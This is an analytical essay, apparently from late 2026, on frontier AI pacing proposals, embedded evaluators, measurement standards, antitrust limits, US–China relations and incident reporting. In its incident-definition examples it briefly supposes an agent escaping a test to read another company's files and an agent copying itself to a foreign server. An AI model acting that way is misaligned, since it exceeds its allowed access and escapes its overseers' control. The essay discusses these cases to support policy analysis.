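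### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that focused on the ability to slow down rather than on measurement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

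The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) put it, but weren't asking for an immediate slowdown. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time". They didn't specify what to measure or what result would justify slowing down, which probably helped people from competing companies sign the same text.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed three steps, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked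 progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes used to train them. They could find out things that can't be learned from an outside test, such as whether the person who approved a training run had read the plan for it. But Amodei's proposal doesn't include a method for turning their observations into a figure that can be compared between companies.

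| Proposal | What to measure | Who would do it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Frontier capabilities, safeguards and progress towards recursive self-improvement | CAISI and assessors it certifies | Mandatory evaluation in the United States, without a power to block releases |
| Altman's July forum | Capabilities and risks | Governments and independent experts | Access to the technology for those who follow the rules |
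| Employees' letter | Not specified | An international effort with US support | The ability to slow automated AI development |
| Amodei's essay | Safety practices, incidents and alignment, including during training | Evaluators embedded in each company | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| OpenAI's September proposal | Capabilities, autonomous research and incidents | CAISI, other institutes and industry bodies | Human review of some processes, with the rest left to governments |

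The proposals could complement each other. Embedded evaluators could collect the figures OpenAI wants standardised, and governments would need such figures before using the tools the employees asked for.

But supporters of slowing down disagree about what should slow. According to The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026), OpenAI defines pacing as keeping alignment research and its use ahead of capabilities, not as holding to a set speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Musk's version would change very little for automated research, because a company could keep its best model from customers and still use it to build the next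 one.

### Why a shared method might help

OpenAI gave three reasons for an international standard, and each is partly convincing.

Because rules are fragmented, countries could count the same incident differently. If an agent running on an unreleased model breaks out of a test and reads files on another company's server without damaging them, a country that counts every unauthorised entry would include the incident. Countries that count only incidents involving released models, or only those that cause serious damage, would not. A shared definition would fix this without requiring the countries to agree on a punishment. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that standards will also create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which would let one regulator rely on another's tests.

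The employees who signed the letter acknowledged that no single laboratory could realistically step back from the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whether measurement would help depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose the outcomes are worth these amounts to one company:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
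|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. The company prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too, so a trusted measurement could be enough by itself.

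If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, whatever the company believes about its rival. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and a measurement standard alone can't solve it. A law penalizing racing by 2.5 would solve it if regulators always detected racing. If they detected it only half the time, the average penalty would be 1.25, and holding back would be better only if *p* were above 75%. Good measurement matters here too, because it makes the penalty credible.

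Nobody knows which of these games the frontier developers are playing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which suggests that they might hold back if others did, but endorsing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. I expect the commercial value of racing while others hold back to rise as AI does more of the research, since a short lead could then grow quickly.

Only a few countries have frontier developers or institutes that can test their models. With a standard format, a country that can't run an evaluation could still read one and notice if the error range or the incident record was missing. It would be less able to tell whether the figures were true, because others would still be running the tests.

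### Developers that decline

The developer that most needs oversight may also be the least willing to accept it. If five careful companies report on their research automation and a sixth refuses, the standard produces detailed information about the five and none about the sixth. The five may also fall behind because they spend time on reviews.

Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, accepted the industry's offer to help set standards on the condition that any agreement is enforceable, SiliconANGLE reported. National laws could enforce the standard without turning it into a treaty. If the standard defined how to calculate the share of research that AI leads, one country could require an outside review at 40% and another at 60%, and both could fine a developer that refused to report. The countries would set different thresholds but get the same measurement for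 the same laboratory, as governments do with car emissions.

Lehane largely takes this view, writing that industry standards should "complement—not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. Amodei also wants voluntary standards alongside legislation, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

Some critics will doubt that binding law would ever follow a voluntary standard, because a company that already meets a respectable voluntary standard can tell legislators that a mandatory one is unnecessary. OpenAI's June blueprint also called for federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. If the override came before that framework, the voluntary standard might be the only one left.

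Governments can also use their purchasing to influence developers. The blueprint would bar US federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That would put pressure on a developer that sells to government, but not on one that keeps its best model for its own research. To cover that developer, a law has to place duties on the company instead of the product, as California's law partly does. Such a law still wouldn't cover a laboratory in a country that declined to pass one.

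### Voluntary in name only

The opposite worry is that a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory without a vote. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, argues that this happened in the United States in mid-2026. An executive order created a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Soon afterwards, the government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security concerns, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. He wrote that the programme had become a licensing system in practice and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence.

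OpenAI has given an assurance that its standards would not create licences, but it can't control how governments use them. The prospect of licensing is also a good argument for having a standard, because an official with no agreed test will find it safest to refuse every release. A published test would let officials approve models that pass, and developers would know what evidence to bring.

CAISI's instability was a more immediate problem. The government hired a director with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic and dismissed him within days, and CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that period. Such an agency could hardly lead an international effort. OpenAI's blueprint addressed part of the problem by proposing that Congress make CAISI permanent, fund it, and add new duties gradually.

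### Companies that write their own test

OpenAI already takes part in SC 42 and the Appia Foundation, and it proposes to help shape the standard for measuring its own research. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, much of the commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint was likewise about why the company had written it.

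A company that writes the test can argue for the definition that suits it, and so benefit without falsifying anything. If the standard counted only research that agents complete without human intervention, a developer could keep its figure low by having people click "approve" once during each task. A company whose agents mainly choose experiments could keep its figure low by arguing for a standard that counts code instead.

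The companies should be included because few other people know how automated research works in practice. Rivalry between them offers some protection against bias, since each developer has a reason to oppose definitions that favor a competitor. But it offers no protection when they would all benefit from a weaker rule, such as a narrow list of processes that need review, so the institutes and independent experts should have the final say on those questions. Before adopting a definition, they could test it on records from several laboratories and publish how much the result changes under alternative definitions.

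OpenAI accepts the principle. Lehane complained that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and wanted democratically accountable standards instead. The September proposal also rules out favouring particular companies or business models. Whether the drafters could follow that rule would depend on who paid for their time, as it does in SC 42.

### Evidence inside the laboratory

Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear enrichment plant, but outsiders rarely see the data centres where developers train frontier models. A rule about the share of research done by agents is even harder to verify, because most of the evidence is in internal logs, conversations and decisions. A company could understate its automation by leaving some agents out of the count, and readers of the published figure would have no way to tell.

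Embedded evaluators are the best available option. They could choose a week at random, compare computing records with the company's reported agent use, and trace a few important decisions back to whoever made them. They would also notice changes between formal assessments. However, their access depends on the company's consent, and the company might still control what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

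Confidential reporting to a government institute would ease this conflict. A developer could give the institute its full records, while the public would see a standard summary and the institute's opinion of it. The blueprint already calls for certified assessors to pass their findings to CAISI. To obtain records from an unwilling company, the institute would need a legal right to them, which CAISI lacks.

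### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. If the leading developers agreed not to train models beyond a certain capability, customers could argue that the developers had conspired to withhold better products. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination most important for pacing is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

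An agreement on method carries much less risk. Competitors routinely agree on common tests, and a shared formula for counting agents' work leaves each company free to do as much of that work as it likes. The risk is greater if companies agree on a threshold, and greater still if they must all stop once it is reached. Exchanging the underlying data can also be risky, because figures on computing power and training plans would help rivals predict one another's products. Developers could avoid this by sending the data to an institute that publishes only totals.

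Technical standard-setting isn't immune from antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited new members to a standards association to vote down a rival plastic product. The US Supreme Court held that they could be liable, although the association was private and its code became binding only when governments adopted it. Closed-model developers who used a safety standard to exclude open models might face a similar claim.

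A binding law built on a voluntary method is again the most convincing reply. If a legislature sets the limit, companies that stop at it are obeying the law, not an agreement with competitors. For cooperation short of a limit, OpenAI's blueprint proposes that the government provide "legal certainty" for companies to exchange threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Such an exemption should name the permitted subjects, because a general one for "safety" could easily cover an agreement about prices or release dates.

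### China

China has frontier developers but is outside the Network, and OpenAI's proposal gives it little reason to follow a standard written there. OpenAI told American readers that leading the effort would strengthen existing U.S. and allied networks. Amodei wants any slowdown to keep democratic countries ahead, and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that after Amodei's essay, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude it from global governance.

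China could still use a method without joining the group that wrote it, and might do so quietly if its own regulators found it useful. Offering the text to SC 42, where China has a vote, would make that easier. Drafters could also begin with incident reporting. A country can warn another that an agent has escaped without revealing how much of its research is automated, and both sides benefit from the warning.

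Another difficulty is that the Trump administration has rejected calls to slow AI development because it fears that China would catch up. This may be one reason OpenAI asked for standards that would not by themselves slow anyone down. The administration could still accept a common way of measuring the speed of AI development without agreeing to slow it.

### What the talks had produced by December 2026

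The companies' talks had led mainly to promises by individual companies. Business Today linked to a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing AI safety for weeks, and to another about accusations that they were seeking "market control". OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and six companies signed the unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and auditors. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

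None of this is a shared measure of research automation. Microsoft came closest to a common measurement when it used OpenAI's test text to compare log-perplexity, but the comparison measured capability rather than research automation and depended on OpenAI's permission.

Governments first addressed AI incidents. On the weekend before OpenAI published its September proposal, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

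No shared severity scale seems to have followed by the beginning of December. Without one, each government has to decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to report. If an agent at an American laboratory copied itself to a server abroad and someone deleted it within an hour, the US government might consider it a contained test failure, while the Chinese government might consider it the kind of event the channel was for. The severity levels in OpenAI's proposal would be immediately useful, and the two governments could adopt them without agreeing on anything else.
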